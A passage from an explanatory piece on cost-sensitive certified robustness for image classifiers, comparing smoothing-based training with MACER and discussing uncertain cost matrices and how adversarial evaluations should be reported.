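A is the most frequent wrong label in an ordinary certificate and the most frequent costly label in the cost-sensitive one. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 70% of the copies correctly as class 1, 25% as class 2 and 5% as class 3. The ordinary radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 0.67), or about 0.30. If only label 3 has a cost, the cost-sensitive radius is 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.64), or about 0.54. Only the cost-sensitive certificate therefore holds against an attacker with a limit of 0.5.

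The defender has to estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. The method uses a cautiously low estimate of p_B and a cautiously high estimate of p_A, so each certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence rather than with certainty.

The training method increases these radii directly, aims for larger ones in the sensitive classes, and weights each costly label by its entry in the matrix. Raising the weight on robustness from 1 to 6 increased the certified share of sensitive images from 22% to 81% but reduced overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. The main experiments used a weight of 3. The next table compares the results with those of MACER, a similar training method that ignores costs.

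| Images and costly mistakes | Certified, MACER | Certified, cost-sensitive | Accuracy, MACER | Accuracy, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any mistake on a cat | 27.3% | 54.8% | 65.9% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a cat labelled as a dog | 54.3% | 92.4% | 65.8% | 67.3% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), any mistake on a petrol pump | 63.8% | 81.1% | 78.2% | 79.6% |
| HAM10k (skin lesions), a missed malignant lesion costs 10 times a false alarm | 21.1% | 34.4% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
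| ImageNet, any mistake on a street sign | 66.0% | 84.0% | 58.5% | 53.4% |

The "certified" columns give the share of sensitive images that the method protects against changes of size 0.5. With changes limited to 0.25, small enough to suit the older method of Zhang and Evans, both methods certified over 92% of cats against the label "dog". The smoothing method's overall accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for the older one.

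### Conditions on the guarantee

A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, but only for changes within the stated limit. It does not cover larger changes or rotations of the image. Zhang and Evans acknowledge that the models they tested are much smaller, and the attackers much more limited, than those that may matter in practice.

The guarantee also applies only to the prediction rule in the proof. Both methods predict the class with the highest score or the most votes, and use the cost matrix only in training and in choosing which labels to rule out. If a hospital added a final minimum-cost step, the certificates would no longer apply. The network might still rank class 1 first after every permitted change, while the final step chose class 3 because missing it has a high cost.

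Finally, a certificate protects correct predictions from attack but doesn't fix the model's existing mistakes. Even with no attacker, the cost-sensitive model for skin lesions detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions, compared with 25.0% for MACER.

### Mistakes with a zero entry

A zero in the cost matrix marks a mistake as harmless, so training can reduce the costly mistakes while increasing the others. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with the smoothing method, mistakes on cats had a cost and mistakes on dogs had none. The error rate on unaltered cats fell from 40.1% with MACER to 11.1%, but the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Under attack, errors also fell for cats and rose for dogs. This is acceptable by the paper's standard as long as overall error stays under control, which is reasonable if mistakes on dogs really are harmless.

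In the hospital example, a missed case of class 3 costs 10 and a false alarm for that class costs 3. Suppose the hospital regards false alarms as a minor nuisance and enters their cost as zero instead. It has 100 scans, 10 of them from class 3. An attacker can cause a mistake on every scan that lacks a certificate against it, and mix-ups between classes 1 and 2 don't count. The certified shares in this example are invented.

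| Training | Missed cases possible | False alarms possible | Damage by the hospital's matrix | Damage at real costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-blind | 4 of 10 | 36 of 90 | 40 | 148 |
| Cost-sensitive | 1 of 10 | 63 of 90 | 10 | 199 |

The new training cuts the worst-case damage by three quarters according to the hospital's own matrix, but raises it by about a third at real costs. It prevents 3 missed cases and allows 27 more false alarms, so it helps against this attacker only if a missed case costs more than 9 times as much as a false alarm, and the real ratio is 10 to 3.

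An attacker who can tamper with only one scan, and can't test it first, must choose which mistake to try to cause. After the cost-sensitive training, attempts to cause a missed case succeed 10% of the time, for an expected damage of 1, and attempts to cause a false alarm succeed 70% of the time, for an expected damage of 2.1. An attacker who knows the real costs but not the zero entries would probably try for a missed case, because that mistake has the higher cost. One who also knows which entries are zero would try for a false alarm and do about twice as much expected damage. Both figures are below the expected damage of 4 that an attacker could do against the cost-blind model. The certificates don't depend on secrecy, but knowing which mistakes they leave out still helps an attacker.

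Some attackers also value mistakes differently from the defender. Someone who profits from unnecessary follow-up scans wants false alarms, and the new training raises this attacker's success rate from 40% to 70%. The hospital could give every mistake some weight in training by entering small positive costs instead of zeros. This would probably weaken protection against missed cases, since the improvements Zhang and Evans measured tended to shrink as more mistakes had positive costs.

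### Defenders who are unsure of their own costs

The hospital's error came from a wrong matrix, and defenders often have only a rough idea of the right one. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, offer a method for two-class problems that doesn't require exact costs. The defender plots every available classifier, at every threshold, by its false-positive and true-positive rates, as on the ROC curve, and then draws the convex hull, the shape a string would take if stretched over the top of the points. A classifier below the hull is never the only best choice, whatever the costs and base rate, so the defender can discard it. Each classifier at a corner of the hull is best for some range of costs.

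Here is an example with three hypothetical detectors and five negatives for every positive:

| Detector | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Best when a missed positive costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 0.5 to 3.1 times as much as a false alarm |
| B | 20% | 60% | never best |
| C | 30% | 90% | 3.1 to 35 times as much as a false alarm |

Flagging nobody is cheapest when a missed positive costs less than half as much as a false alarm, and flagging everybody is cheapest when it costs more than 35 times as much. Provost and Fawcett consider a defender who estimates that a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed positive $200 to $250, which makes a missed positive 10 to 25 times as costly. Detector C is best throughout this range, so the defender can choose it without narrowing the estimates. But a defender who can't say whether a missed tumour is 10 or 100 times worse than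 a false alarm, a question Hartnett and colleagues raised, would have to choose between detector C and flagging everybody.

Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping all the classifiers on the hull and choosing between them when the system is in use. They prove that the expected cost of this combination is no higher than that of any single available classifier, for any costs and any base rate. When costs or fraud levels change, the defender calculates a new slope and picks the matching point on the hull. The method also works for a team that can't state its costs but knows how many cases its staff can check.

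The proof assumes known, fixed error rates, but an attack changes them. A defender with certificates could instead plot worst-case rates, counting every positive without a certificate as missed and every negative without one as a false alarm. The defender could then use the same argument to find the detectors with the lowest worst-case cost.

With more than two classes, the defender has to work with an uncertain matrix. Hartnett and colleagues left the effect of a noisy cost matrix for later work, but part of the answer follows from the formula for expected cost. The costs enter it as a simple sum, so a defender who considers several matrices possible gets the lowest expected cost by predicting with their average. In the earlier example, where a missed case of class 3 costs either 5 or 20, the hospital should therefore use the average matrix's threshold of about 0.19.

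This average depends heavily on the choice of units, as it did for the attacker. Suppose a missed tumour is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If the defender fixes the cost of a false alarm at 1, the average cost of a missed tumour is 370 and the threshold is about 0.3%. Fixing the cost of a missed tumour at 1 instead gives an average false-alarm cost of 0.037 and a threshold of about 3.6%. The defender therefore has to decide which of the two costs is uncertain before taking an average.

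Certificates are easier to reuse when the costs are in doubt. The size of the costs doesn't affect whether a trained network has a certificate for a given image and wrong label, so a defender can record the failures once for every pair of classes, then calculate the worst-case damage under each plausible matrix. In the hospital example, the defender would have found the 63 possible false alarms before anyone had settled what a false alarm costs.

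### What an evaluation should report

Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, set out guidelines for testing classifiers used in security. They ask evaluators to state the system's goal, the possible designs, the adversary's information, capabilities and goals, and the evaluation's measure of success and assumptions. They call a system secure if it meets its target against every attacker with the stated capabilities.

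One of their examples is an intrusion detector that raises an alarm for 75% of attacks and 50% of normal events. If both errors cost the same, the operator should investigate nothing one time in five and follow the alarms the rest of the time. The error rate is then 40%, however often the attacker chooses to strike. The same calculation works with unequal costs. If a missed attack costs 9 and a needless investigation costs 1, the operator should investigate everything 7 times out of 11 and otherwise follow the alarms. This keeps the average cost at 9/11, or about 0.82, at any attack frequency, even if the attacker knows the costs and the operator's strategy.

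Cárdenas and Baras separate attackers who want the opposite of what the evaluation measures from those with a goal of their own, such as avoiding detection. When the measure is expected cost, the former are cost-maximising attackers, while many of the latter are evaders. The guidelines have no separate entry for the cost matrix, so an evaluation of a cost-sensitive classifier needs some further details:

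| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Whether the attacker has the network, a surrogate or only queries, and whether this includes the final decision step |
| Knowledge of the matrix | Exact costs, ratios, sensitive classes, a range, a prior or nothing, and whether the attacker knows which entries are zero |
| Whose costs | Whether the attacker maximises the defender's losses or their own gains, with both tables if they differ |
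| Query budget | The number of queries allowed and how many the system may flag before it blocks the attacker |
| Limits and rule | The permitted changes and whether the defender uses minimum-cost or maximum-probability prediction |

Even in simple cases, it matters whose costs the matrix uses. Zhang and Evans note that labelling a harmless program as malicious may cost the defender something, while an attacker may benefit only from getting a malicious program labelled as harmless. The matrix for everyday mistakes therefore probably differs from the matrix for attacks.

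The evaluation should also give results both with the matrix revealed to the attacker and with it hidden. For the hidden case, it has to specify what the attacker assumes instead, for example that all errors cost the same. Suppose the average cost per image is 3.0 when the attacker makes this assumption and 3.5 when the attacker has the real matrix, and certificates limit it to 5. Hiding the matrix then reduces the average cost by 0.5 against these attacks, and the true worst case is between 3.5 and 5. Knowing the matrix can't hurt the attacker, so if the average cost were higher with the matrix hidden, the informed attack would be badly designed.

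It is best to repeat the hidden test with several query budgets. If the classifier's decisions depend on the matrix, an attacker with more queries can learn more of the cost ratios, and the hidden result should move towards the revealed one. The budget at which the two results match measures how long secrecy would protect the defender.
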